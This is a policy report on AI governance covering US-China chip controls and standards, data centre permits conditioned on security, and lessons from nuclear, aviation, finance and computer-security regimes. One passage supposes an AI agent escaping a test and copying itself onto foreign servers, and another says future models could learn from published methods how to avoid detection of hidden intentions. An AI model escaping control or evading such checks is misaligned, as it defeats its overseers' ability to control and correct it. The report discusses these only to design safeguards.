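China's objections go beyond its WTO complaint about the chip controls. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes exclusive groups and coercive measures that stop other countries developing AI. In a report that is not a government statement, Zeng and colleagues argue that controls hinder cooperation and have failed to stop AI spreading. But China does not oppose export controls in principle. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that expand the country's economic security powers, some of them modelled on American ones.

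China has also invested heavily in standards. In 2024 several ministries set targets of creating more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026 and taking part in more than 20 international ones. Some Chinese standards are more specific than ISO/IEC 42001. In a 2024 document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions for a generative AI service. In random samples, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

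The document includes a pass mark, which international AI standards mostly lack, but many of its questions concern politics. One group of risks covers content that violates "core socialist values". Any country could use the procedure for drawing samples and counting failures if it set its own criteria for what counts as a failure. China's AI Safety Governance Framework overlaps more with Western concerns because it also addresses the loss of human control over AI.

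Chinese companies have practical reasons to stay in international standards work whatever happens to chip exports. They sell phones, network equipment and AI services abroad, and an international standard that reflects their products makes those sales easier. Beijing can also use its place in ISO and IEC to support its claim that the United States, not China, is dividing the world.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

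After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. President Trump and President Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) describe what each side said afterwards.

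| Point | Source | Form |
|---|---|---|
| An AI dialogue and an incident channel | US government | Announced in September |
| A need for some "joint guardrails" | President Trump | Spoken, without details |
| AI should remain "always under human control" | China | China's account of the Shenzhen talks |
| Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Spoken, and in no written statement released after the talks |

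Only some of this is firm enough to support further agreement. A statement that AI should stay under human control commits neither side to a test, a limit or a deadline. Bessent's point is more specific, but either government could later deny having agreed to it. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published President Biden and President Xi's agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

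The incident channel could be the most useful of the four if officials on both sides know when to use it. For that, they would need shared definitions and severity levels, which neither the September announcement nor the Shenzhen statements appear to provide.

### Leverage or obstacle

Supporters of controls sometimes argue that the United States can trade access to chips for better behaviour, and importing countries provide some evidence for this. The United Arab Emirates accepted American security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. Malaysia told its data centres to comply within days of the November announcement.

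But these concessions covered security, investment and diversion. The United States has not asked importers to adopt a common standard for testing frontier models, so nobody knows what they would concede to adopt it. Private deals may make such a standard less attractive, because a country that has already negotiated its chip supply gains little from meeting another requirement.

The leverage argument is much weaker for China. Leverage works when the other side believes that complying will end the pressure. Many of the controls on China are meant to slow its AI development, so a Chinese developer could pass every safety test and still be unable to buy the newest chips. Washington's conditions for H200 sales do not include safety tests on Chinese models. It could add them, but Beijing might block the purchases rather than allow foreign assessors into its leading laboratories.

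China still has reasons to cooperate under export controls. It has stayed active in SC 42 despite four years of tightening chip rules. The incident channel was announced in the same month that US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and the Shenzhen talks were held in the same month as the remote access rule. China also has reason to fear AI accidents and terrorism, whatever its access to chips.

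Zeng and colleagues may still be right that cooperation would have gone further without the controls, but the talks are not enough to establish this, because nobody can observe what the two governments would otherwise have agreed. The effect probably depends on what a standard covers. Controls give China good reason to reject a standard for tracking chips or counting foreign compute, since BIS could use the results against it. They matter much less for agreeing whether a runaway agent counts as a serious incident.

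### Subjects that rivals could share

Rivals can most easily agree to share information that each needs from the other and that would do little to help anyone build a better model or weapon.

| Subject | What sharing might give away | Prospect of a US–Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| Incident severity levels and urgent contacts | Little, if reports leave out technical details | Good |
| How to report the conditions of a test | Little about any particular model | Good |
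| How to find a model's strongest capabilities | Techniques that also help people misuse it | Limited to harmless tasks |
| Biological and cyber test questions | The steps that attackers find hardest | Poor |
| How to protect model weights | Weak points in the defences | General principles only |
| Tracking chips and counting compute | Evidence for enforcing US controls | Poor while the controls last |

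If an American company's agent escaped from a test and copied itself onto servers in Shenzhen, the Chinese operators would urgently need to know which servers it had reached, when the copying started, whether the company had stopped it, and whom to call. A standard could require the company to report these facts within an hour. The operators would not need to know how the company trained the model or what else it can do, so the standard could leave the technical investigation to the company's own regulator.

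Such a warning is also fairly easy to check. If the company reports that the agent reached ten servers, the servers' operators can look for it in their own logs. This makes incident warnings more suitable for rivals than most safety promises, which outsiders can check only with access to a developer's data centre. Neither government would report a deliberate spying operation, so the standard would cover only accidents and would sometimes lead to arguments about whether an intrusion was accidental.

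Test methods for dangerous capabilities are harder to agree on, because even a result can be sensitive. If a developer reports that its model can break into power grids, a rival learns why the model is worth stealing. The two countries could compare their methods on harmless tasks, such as finding planted bugs in a practice program, and then apply them privately to dangerous ones. Each country would learn whether the other's testers were competent without seeing their results on weapons.

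Methods for catching a model that hides its intentions may need to be kept secret, even among allies. If a standards body publishes such a method, the text may end up in the training data for future models, which could learn to avoid detection. But the US exemption covers only standards that are published or intended for publication, so an American company would generally need a licence to share a secret method with a listed company such as Zhipu, even if both governments thought sharing it would make everyone safer.

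## Should faster data centre permits depend on meeting standards?

Export licences give the US government no leverage over a company that builds its data centre in the United States. Faster approvals might, because a developer in a hurry has a reason to accept security conditions in return. This works only if faster approval lets the data centre open sooner, and the government already offers many faster approvals without such conditions. A January 2025 executive order attached security and model-testing conditions to data centres on federal sites. President Trump revoked it six months later, and in December 2026 he signed a permitting law whose main provisions include neither kind of condition.

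### Where a project loses time

In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the huge cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned that large new sites might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power plant completed in 2023 had taken about five years to go from connection request to operation. In a memo to the White House science office, Lehane (2025) wrote that critical equipment often takes more than two years to arrive, and that one Midwestern transmission line took 13 years to complete.

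Federal environmental review is often a smaller obstacle, and some projects on private land do not need it. AiSeek's *Trump signs BAAJA, targeting energy reviews that take about 4.5 years* (2026) attributes the figure in its title to the White House. That figure matches the average for full environmental impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018, when the median was about three and a half years. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for these statements and a one-year limit for simpler reviews, so 4.5 years probably overstates the wait for a new project.

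Local consent has no fixed timetable, and a refusal can end a project. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year, and in early 2026 New York legislators proposed a three-year statewide pause.

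Much of this work can happen at the same time, so a developer that saves a year on environmental review gains nothing if it still has to wait for power.

### Two executive orders

President Biden's order of 14 January 2025 told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease for frontier AI data centres (Federal Register, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025). President Trump's order of 23 July revoked it and covered far more projects (Federal Register, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025).

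| | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Frontier AI data centres on leased federal land | AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, plus related power and equipment projects |
| What developers get | A site, with a target of full operation by the end of 2027 | Simpler environmental reviews, possible loans or tax incentives, and access to some federal land |
| Security | Cyber, physical and supply-chain standards that NIST would choose, covering model weights | No standard |
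| Model testing | An agreement with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to help assess models for serious risks | None |
| Power | Enough new clean power to match the site's use hour by hour | No clean-power condition; supports gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Costs | The developer pays for new power lines, environmental reviews and eventual removal | No equivalent condition |

The January order's testing term only required developers to sign a memorandum to support joint research and evaluations. The order set no pass mark and did not let the institute stop a release, though the term covered any model developed, run or stored at the site.

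The order's security term was potentially much stricter, but NIST had yet to choose the standards, so bidders could not know what compliance would cost. The order also asked developers to report their investors, plan to offer spare computing power to small companies, and use or plan to use American-made chips. The hourly clean-power rule could well have been harder to meet than the security rules, since a campus that relied on solar power would need batteries or another clean source every night.

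The order lasted 190 days, and no data centre ever operated under its terms. Nobody knows whether the conditions would have put developers off.

The July order removes permitting steps instead of adding them. Agencies can exempt some kinds of work from detailed environmental review. They also presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost gives the government too little control to require such a review. They can hold a single endangered species consultation to cover the next ten years of common construction work, instead of one for each project. The order's only security language concerns which projects qualify, where the money goes and how the military leases land on its bases.

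The Energy Department asked companies in April 2025 how to develop AI infrastructure on its land, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. The day after the July order, the department named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The order does not require a security standard at these sites, but it does not stop the department from writing one into a lease.

### Where reform stands in December 2026

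Congress has since gone further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 in November. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to *U.S. House of Representatives vote on Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). The president signed it two days later.

The permitting law's main changes limit the scope and length of reviews under two major environmental laws, make permits harder to revoke, and give the federal government more say over some interstate power lines (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). Opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue, down from five years (Inquisitr, *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects*, 2026). Renewable energy developers, oil and gas companies and the AFL-CIO union federation supported the bill, while many environmental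 advocates and several tribal groups opposed it.

The one condition the law puts on data centres is that they pay for the grid upgrades they need. Congress was therefore willing to impose a condition, but it did not require better protection of model weights.

Grid rules are still changing. The energy secretary had asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write rules for connecting large users of electricity, but in June 2026 FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their own rules or change them. It wants faster studies, clearer costs, and new services for customers that can reduce their demand. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that this was less than the administration wanted. The orders did not by themselves change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC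 Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*).

PJM runs the grid in 13 mostly eastern states and Washington, DC. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested that a "large load" could mean a new customer needing at least 50 megawatts at a single site. FERC later paused the case for 90 days so that PJM could consult its members. On 16 November, PJM proposed to study requests from data centres and power plants together in one year-long review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). FERC normally has 60 days to act on such a proposal, so it would decide by mid-January 2027.

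### Faster permits in return for security

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed "special compute zones" in 2025. The federal government would pick areas where companies could build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts. It would speed up approvals and help with power, and the companies would commit to strong security in return.

Governments have good reasons to ask for security at the permit stage. If a foreign government steals a developer's weights, the developer suffers only part of the harm, so it is likely to spend too little on preventing theft. Isolated networks and secure rooms are also cheaper to include in a new building than to add to a finished one. And the arrangement needs no new licensing system, because a company that dislikes the terms can build elsewhere at the normal speed.

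That last feature also limits how far the government can trade faster permits for meeting standards. Most American data centres are on private land, and BAAJA has shortened federal reviews for projects whether or not they protect model weights. A developer will not accept new conditions in return for faster reviews it already gets.

The government could offer faster grid connections instead. Grid operators are already moving towards a similar exchange, giving data centres power sooner if they can cut their demand when the grid is under strain. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, Savalia (2026) expects flexible customers to benefit most from the new rules. OpenAI told the White House that it designs its data centres to cut demand in this way.

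Protecting model weights, though, does not directly help the grid as flexibility does. Federal law bars grid operators from unduly discriminating between customers. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Moving a data centre down the queue for weak cyber security would be even harder for a grid operator to justify.

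The government's best remaining offers are federal land, loans and tax incentives. A lease of federal land is especially suitable because its terms can apply for as long as the data centre operates, and the government can end it after a serious breach. An ordinary permit is a poor substitute, particularly now that BAAJA has made permits harder to revoke.

OpenAI would reward companies with legal protection instead of faster permits. Lehane's memo requests faster environmental reviews and grid connections with no security conditions attached. It separately proposes that companies which work with CAISI should be exempt from state laws on frontier model safety, and that future federal rules should protect companies that meet recognised standards. Exemption from state law could appeal to a developer that already has all the electricity it needs. But companies that work with CAISI might then avoid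 the independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

### A one-gigawatt campus

OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $500 billion on ten gigawatts of data centres, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. At the power use assumed earlier, a one-gigawatt campus could run about 700,000 H100s and complete the earlier example's training run in about four days.

Suppose a developer wants to build this campus on a federal site, and the lease sets five requirements.

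| Requirement | Possible standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sound management of information security | ISO/IEC 27001 | An accredited certifier |
| Specific controls on computers and staff | FedRAMP High | An independent assessor |
| Resistance to a well-funded attacker | Attack tests based on RAND's levels | Testers with security clearances |
| Access to models for risk assessment | An agreement based on a common test method | CAISI |
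| Reports on energy and water use | ISO/IEC 30134 | An auditor, using meter readings |

CAISI would test models after the campus opened, so its work would not have to delay construction. The final security check might take two months. The table below assumes that construction takes 18 months and starts when the environmental review ends. It also assumes that the utility works on the grid connection from the beginning.

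| Months from the start | Ordinary route | Faster review only, with conditions | Faster review and grid connection, with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review ends | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Buildings are ready | 42 | 30 | 30 |
| Grid connection is ready | 48 | 48 | 30 |
| Security check ends | None | 32 | 32 |
| Campus opens | 48 | 48 | 32 |

In the middle column, the developer meets every condition but opens no sooner. In the last column, it opens 16 months earlier, provided that at the start it orders transformers and other equipment that is slow to arrive.

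Whether that is worthwhile depends on costs, and the figures here are only assumptions. Extra security costs $500 million during construction and $50 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in total. Once running, the campus earns $2 billion a year in profit. Its chips and servers cost $35 billion and lose their value evenly over five years, so each month they sit idle wastes about $580 million.

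Opening 16 months early brings in about $2.7 billion of extra profit. If the chips are already installed, they lose about $1.2 billion in value during the two-month security check. After that loss and the $1 billion for security, the developer is only $500 million better off. One more month of waiting for inspectors would cost about $750 million in lost value and profit, and turn the gain into a loss.

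If inspectors instead check each building before its chips arrive, the campus can open at month 30. The extra profit rises to $3 billion, and the developer keeps $2 billion of it. In this example, inspection timing matters more than the price of security measures. The lease should include a deadline for inspectors as well as for the developer. It could also allow ordinary work that doesn't involve frontier model weights until the campus passes inspection.

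### Britain and the European Union

Britain began setting up AI Growth Zones in 2025, starting with Culham in Oxfordshire. It looks for sites that can get at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030 and offers help with planning and grid connections. The government has also promised cheaper electricity from April 2027 for zones in Scotland and northern England, where new demand can ease pressure on the grid.

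Britain's AI Growth Zones are mainly a way to get data centres built, and companies do not have to submit their models for testing to use one. Britain deals with security separately. A bill from November 2025 would extend cyber security duties to larger data centres wherever they are, so companies could not avoid the duties by building outside a zone. The AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The drawback of this separation is that Britain gets no extra security in return for faster planning.

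The European Commission's plans come closer to offering easier permits in exchange for meeting standards. In April 2025 it set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and proposed simpler permitting for projects that use energy and water efficiently. It also wants public money to help build up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips.

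These conditions concern resources, so a data centre could qualify with very efficient cooling even if it protected model weights poorly. The EU has less need to test models through permits, because the AI Act already covers general-purpose models sold there. It could add security to its permitting conditions fairly easily, since developers already have to show that they meet conditions before they get faster permits.

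### Why conditions can move construction

Suppose a developer can open a data centre campus in 30 months in Texas or 31 months in Canada. If only the United States adds a two-month security check, Texas takes 32 months and the developer may choose Canada. If both countries require the same check, Texas is again a month faster. A common standard therefore keeps the check from changing which site is faster, although it doesn't speed up either one.

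American states can also undercut each other. If California demanded a security certificate before approving a data centre, a developer could build in Arizona instead and keep the same federal obligations and access to chips. Conditions on federal leases avoid some of this competition because they apply in every state, though the developer can still choose private land.

A common standard also matters because developers keep copies of the same model in several places, and a thief needs only one copy. If a company stores its weights in Texas, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, strict rules in Texas would do little good while the other two sites were easy targets. Mutual recognition of security audits would make it easier to hold all three sites to the same requirements.

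The January 2025 order provided an opening for this by directing the secretary of state to plan AI infrastructure with allies, according to the summary of *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* in the policy database AGORA. The July order revoked the entire January order, including that instruction. A group of allies could make a difference without including every country, because few places can supply a gigawatt of power quickly. But a country with cheap power and plenty of chips would still gain by staying out.

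### Objections to the bargain

Advocates of faster building worry that each condition, even a reasonable one, slows the reform a little more. The January 2025 order supports their concern, because it combined security with clean power, labour standards, help for small companies and American chipmaking, and listed 16 things for officials to consider when choosing a developer. A better deal would set few conditions, publish them before bidding starts and let inspectors work during construction. The one-gigawatt example suggests that even a good security rule can make the deal unattractive if the government has too few people to check compliance.

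Another objection is that a permit covers a building, while the danger comes from a model. A developer can train a model at a secure federal site and then copy the weights to a rented data centre abroad. The building may also stand for 30 years, and the model, the tenant and the best methods of attack will change many times in that period. Lease terms can require regular inspections and forbid copying weights to less secure sites, but they cannot replace a law that applies to the developer everywhere. Model testing requirements in particular belong in such a law.

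Many data centre operators do not train models. They rent space or chips to others, or run finished models for customers. The July order's definition includes these uses as well as training, so a rule for every project above 100 megawatts would make some operators promise tests of models they do not control. Whoever holds frontier weights should have to protect them, even at a site that only runs finished models, but the duty to test should fall on the developer, because only the developer can properly arrange the tests. An operator could refuse to host frontier weights from a developer that has not arranged them.

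Local opposition may be the hardest problem for the bargain to solve, because it is mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Protecting a data centre against foreign spies will not change the vote of a county board worried about its wells. Extra guards and secrecy might make residents more suspicious.

Standards for energy and water could help more with local consent, especially if an operator publishes its expected use before the vote and pays a penalty for exceeding it. States are also dealing with the cost of power directly. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that special electricity tariffs for large users are spreading as states take a more active role. According to the law firm White & Case, FERC's orders call for agreements that require large users to pay a minimum amount towards the cost of the grid. Residents can check the effect of these measures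 on their own bills, which gives them a better reason to accept a data centre than a security certificate would.

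## Has combining supply controls with international standards worked before?

For decades, governments have made access to nuclear fuel, airline routes, foreign banks and public contracts depend on meeting international standards. Several proposals for a new AI body borrow from these schemes. The schemes have worked best where inspectors could check something that changes slowly and where compliance brought a clear reward. Only the nuclear scheme is strictly a supply control, since the others restrict access to customers or banks.

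| Case | What a country or company can lose | Who writes the standard | Who inspects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear supply | Reactors, fuel and equipment | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its member states | IAEA inspectors | Exporters agreed on a strict condition, then exempted India |
| Aviation | New routes to the United States | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA); ICAO also runs its own audits | Several countries rebuilt their regulators |
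| Finance | Easy dealings with foreign banks | The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Experts from other governments | Laws improved more than enforcement |
| Computer security | Government contracts | National security agencies, with ISO and IEC | Private laboratories, supervised by national certifiers | Countries stopped recognising many certificates |

### Nuclear supply

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first guidelines required IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting for nuclear material, on members' nuclear exports. A buyer could therefore let inspectors into an imported reactor but keep them out of one it had built itself.

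Full-scope safeguards close that gap by covering all the nuclear material in a country. The government declares what it has, and IAEA inspectors check the records, take measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering. They aim to notice if a country diverts roughly enough material for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

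Several exporters adopted this condition on their own before the group did. By October 1991 Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands required full-scope safeguards and Italy planned to, according to the summary of a British document, *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023). Germany, with Australia's support, proposed adding the requirement to the group's guidelines. Less than six months later, in Warsaw, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) made it a condition of all significant new exports to countries other than the recognised nuclear-weapon states. There were 27 participating countries, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 15 July 1992 vol 211 c735W* (1992). The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 had made the issue more urgent, and exporters that already applied the condition had good reason to want their competitors to do the same.

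Most countries had already accepted full-scope safeguards under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the decision mainly affected the few that had not. Argentina and Brazil agreed to them in December 1991, before the Warsaw meeting, in large part because military rule had ended and relations between the two countries were improving. India refused. Its power stations ran short of uranium, but it kept its weapons programme and tested weapons again in 1998.

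In September 2008, the suppliers exempted India. President George W. Bush's administration wanted India as a strategic partner, and several exporters wanted to sell it reactors. In return, India placed 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and repeated its promise not to test. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the countries that held out before the group reached consensus.

The exemption helped by putting more Indian reactors under inspection. But it also gave India trade that other countries had obtained by giving up nuclear weapons, and importing fuel for power stations left India more of its own uranium for weapons. China later sold Pakistan two more reactors, arguing that an older contract covered them. The condition had lasted 16 years before its strongest supporter wanted an exception. Washington's private chip deals in the Gulf suggest that the main supporter of a standard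 for chip buyers could want exceptions much sooner.

### Aviation

ICAO, a UN agency, sets safety standards that its member states are expected to follow under a 1944 treaty. In the early 1990s the United States began checking whether other governments were following them. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* assesses a country's regulator, not its airlines. A small team, including safety inspectors and a lawyer, typically visits for a week and works through a checklist based on eight elements of safety oversight, such as adequate laws, qualified staff, regular inspections and a way to resolve problems.

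A country that meets the ICAO standards on all eight is in Category 1. If it fails on any of them, the FAA first discusses the findings with its government and can then put it in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any or start selling seats jointly with American airlines.

Early results were poor. *Aviation Safety*, a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that 16 of the 26 countries assessed between August 1991 and September 1993 did not meet international standards. Li (1994), in testimony to Congress also titled *Aviation Safety*, said that some had no inspectors or aviation regulations at all. By September 1994 the FAA had assessed 30 countries, of which 17 met the standards, nine failed and four had conditional ratings. Some of the 17 had initially failed but improved with the FAA's help.

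By April 2025, only four of the 84 entries on the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) list were in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of eastern Caribbean states. Some larger countries had regained Category 1 after a downgrade.

| Country | Downgrade | Return to Category 1 | Time in Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | Just over a year |
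| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | Over nine years |
| Malaysia | November 2019 | October 2022 | Nearly three years |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | Over two years |

These recoveries took work. ICAO's *The Restoration of Malaysia's Air Safety Rating to Category 1*, Malaysia's own account, describes an 18-month overhaul of its aviation authority. The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Checks also continue after recovery. The FAA completed another audit of India in November 2026, according to an official cited by the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026).

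The 2025 list makes the programme look more successful than it was, because the FAA removes countries that have no air service to the United States and have stopped dealing with the agency. Of the nine countries that failed in 1994, only the Dominican Republic is on it, in Category 1. Some of the other eight may have recovered before the FAA removed them. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, listed nine Category 2 entries in June 2021. By April 2025, three had recovered, three were still in Category 2 and three were no longer listed.

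American pressure also does little for countries whose airlines have no plans to fly to the United States. ICAO's own audits cover far more than the FAA's. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* found that between 2022 and 2024, states had implemented an average of 69 percent of the audited requirements, but only 57 percent of those on resolving safety problems. Better compliance probably saves lives, though the evidence is only a correlation. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) found a relationship between countries' compliance and their fatality rates, but the rates were also associated with national income and population.

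Still, this is the most encouraging of the four cases. The FAA holds governments to standards they have already accepted and tells them what to fix. The penalty is also mild enough for the FAA to use. A downgrade now mainly stops a country's airlines from expanding their service to the United States, whereas in 1994 airlines from countries that failed the FAA's assessment could not fly their own aircraft there.

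### Finance

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its 40 recommendations cover matters such as how banks identify customers and how police trace illegal money. Governments evaluate one another, and FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a list often called the grey list. Listed countries have committed to fixing the problems within an agreed time, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). The pressure comes from foreign banks, which may ask customers from listed countries more questions, delay their payments or drop them. FATF itself does not issue fines.

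Countries can get off FATF's list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa in October 2025 (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025). Nigeria and South Africa had each been on the list for 32 months. In June 2026, FATF removed Algeria and Namibia and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to the department.

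Countries have done better at passing laws that meet FATF standards than at making them work. FATF's 2022 review found that 76 percent of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and procedures overall, up from 36 percent in 2012. About half had adequate laws for identifying who really owns a company, but only 9 percent were effective at it in practice. A government under pressure can pass a law in months, but training investigators and winning cases takes years. BIS could face the same problem if it asked importing countries to pass laws on chip diversion without checking whether they enforced them.

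Grey-listing can be expensive for the listed country. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Kida and Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. An earlier Center for Global Development study of payment records found up to 10 percent fewer payments into listed countries and no change in the number going out. Both studies had to separate the effect of listing from that of the political and economic trouble that often comes with it, so the exact figures are uncertain.

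About 40 members write the rules that FATF applies to some 200 countries and territories, so most of the countries affected have no direct vote. Being on FATF's grey list is hardest on countries with few trained officials and many families who rely on money from relatives abroad. Burkina Faso was fighting an insurgency the whole time it was listed. Banks may also avoid a listed country entirely because checking each customer is too expensive, which punishes honest businesses for their government's failings. Lenders and chip suppliers could react the same way to a public list of countries with weak AI oversight, even if governments meant it only as a warning.

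### Computer security

The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for testing the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. They grew out of separate American, Canadian and European rules. A company pays an approved private laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national agency checks the work and issues a certificate. Some governments buy only certified products for sensitive uses, which gives companies a reason to seek certification.

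Under an agreement from 2000, members recognised one another's certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. A higher level means a more thorough examination, not necessarily a more secure product. In September 2014 the members adopted a narrower agreement. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cyber security agency, BSI, explains that the new agreement covers evaluations only up to the second level, unless they follow a "collaborative protection profile", a shared set of requirements and tests for one type of product, such as a firewall.

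The members wanted results that were comparable, reproducible and cost-effective. At the higher levels, however, results depended heavily on the laboratory's judgement, and a company could choose both the laboratory and the country that certified its product. Evaluations were also slow. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 and received a fourth-level certificate for it in October 2002, a year after releasing its successor, Windows XP. *Common Criteria Evaluation*, a product manual, mentions the criticism that software could be out of date by the time it was certified.

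The agreement continued after its members narrowed what they recognised. It had 26 members when they announced the changes, according to Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, and Cyprus joined in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A group of European countries still recognised higher levels among themselves. Governments that know each other's laboratories well can accept more from one another than members of a large group can.

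Of the four cases, this is the most similar to testing frontier models. Two laboratories can get very different scores from the same AI model, and developers change their models more often than Microsoft changed Windows. A mutual recognition agreement for AI should therefore begin with common tests for a few specific capabilities, and let each country decide for itself whether a model is "safe" overall.

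### WAPI, a standard used against foreign suppliers

China tried to use a national standard to control access to its market for wireless equipment. In November 2003 the government announced that all such equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security system, instead of the one in ordinary Wi-Fi. The government treated WAPI's encryption method as a state secret and gave it to only 11 Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo (Gao, *WAPI*, 2008). Foreign companies had to reach a manufacturing agreement with one of these competitors.

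China had a real security concern, because the original Wi-Fi encryption was easy to break. Gao considers WAPI more secure than the Wi-Fi of the time, while Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, thought this unclear. Outsiders could not settle the question while WAPI's encryption method was secret.

Foreign suppliers refused to cooperate. Intel announced in April 2004 that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips, and the Wi-Fi Alliance threatened to stop shipments to China. The US secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative had already written to Beijing in March, warning that the policy would isolate China "from the larger world market" (ANSI, 2004). China had few alternatives, since only one Chinese company had certified WAPI products, and these were expensive and partly incompatible with existing Wi-Fi.

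On 21 April 2004 China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely. In return, the United States promised to ease export restrictions on some high-tech products. The two governments in effect traded a standard for access to technology, although China acted under US pressure and the trade was not part of a plan.

China then asked ISO and IEC to adopt WAPI. Three of China's five experts missed a meeting in Florida in November 2004 because the United States had refused them visas, and the Chinese delegation walked out of two later meetings. In March 2006 WAPI won eight of 30 votes, while the rival Wi-Fi standard won 24 of 31. Some members objected that WAPI used a secret method, so they could not rule out a back door. *The Rise of China in Technology Standards*, a report for the US congressional commission USCC, concludes that standards unique to China have mostly failed in the market.

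China's WAPI wireless security standard failed because China needed foreign chips more than foreign chipmakers needed to accept its terms. The United States is in a much stronger position with AI chips, so buyers could find it harder to refuse an American standard. They would still have good reason to distrust a standard that they could not inspect and that favoured American companies. An American check on chip locations would be easier to accept if foreign engineers could examine the software and American companies abroad also had to pass the check.

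### Suppliers and rewards in frontier AI

Frontier AI has fewer key suppliers than nuclear technology did, so it better meets the first condition for success. The Warsaw decision needed 27 countries, while the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could together control most of the supply of advanced chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules are therefore a useful model for an arrangement like Belfield's chip agreement, as long as the suppliers do not exempt customers they favour.

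Supply can spread, though. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold equipment for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea, outside the suppliers' rules. Huawei is already an alternative, though inferior, source of AI chips. Models with published weights have spread further than chips.

The reward for compliance depends on the country. For Malaysia or Brazil, easier chip licences could be worth as much as new routes to the United States were to Mexico. A country that fell short could keep the chips it had while it improved. Practical help would also matter, because a poor country may be held back more by a shortage of inspectors than by unwillingness to comply.

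China would gain almost no access to chips by complying with international AI standards. Russia is in a similar position on the FAA's list. The United States closed its airspace to Russian airlines in 2022, so Russia would gain no American routes even if it met every ICAO standard. American developers already have the chips, so only a law or a large customer could give them a comparable reason to comply.

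### What inspectors can measure

Inspectors have less access to frontier AI than they had in the other cases. The FAA can assess a country in a week partly because the country has a regulator to visit, with laws, staff and inspection records. Few countries have an equivalent for frontier models, though the EU's AI Office probably comes closest. A government that wanted to copy the aviation programme would first have to help other countries set up such regulators.

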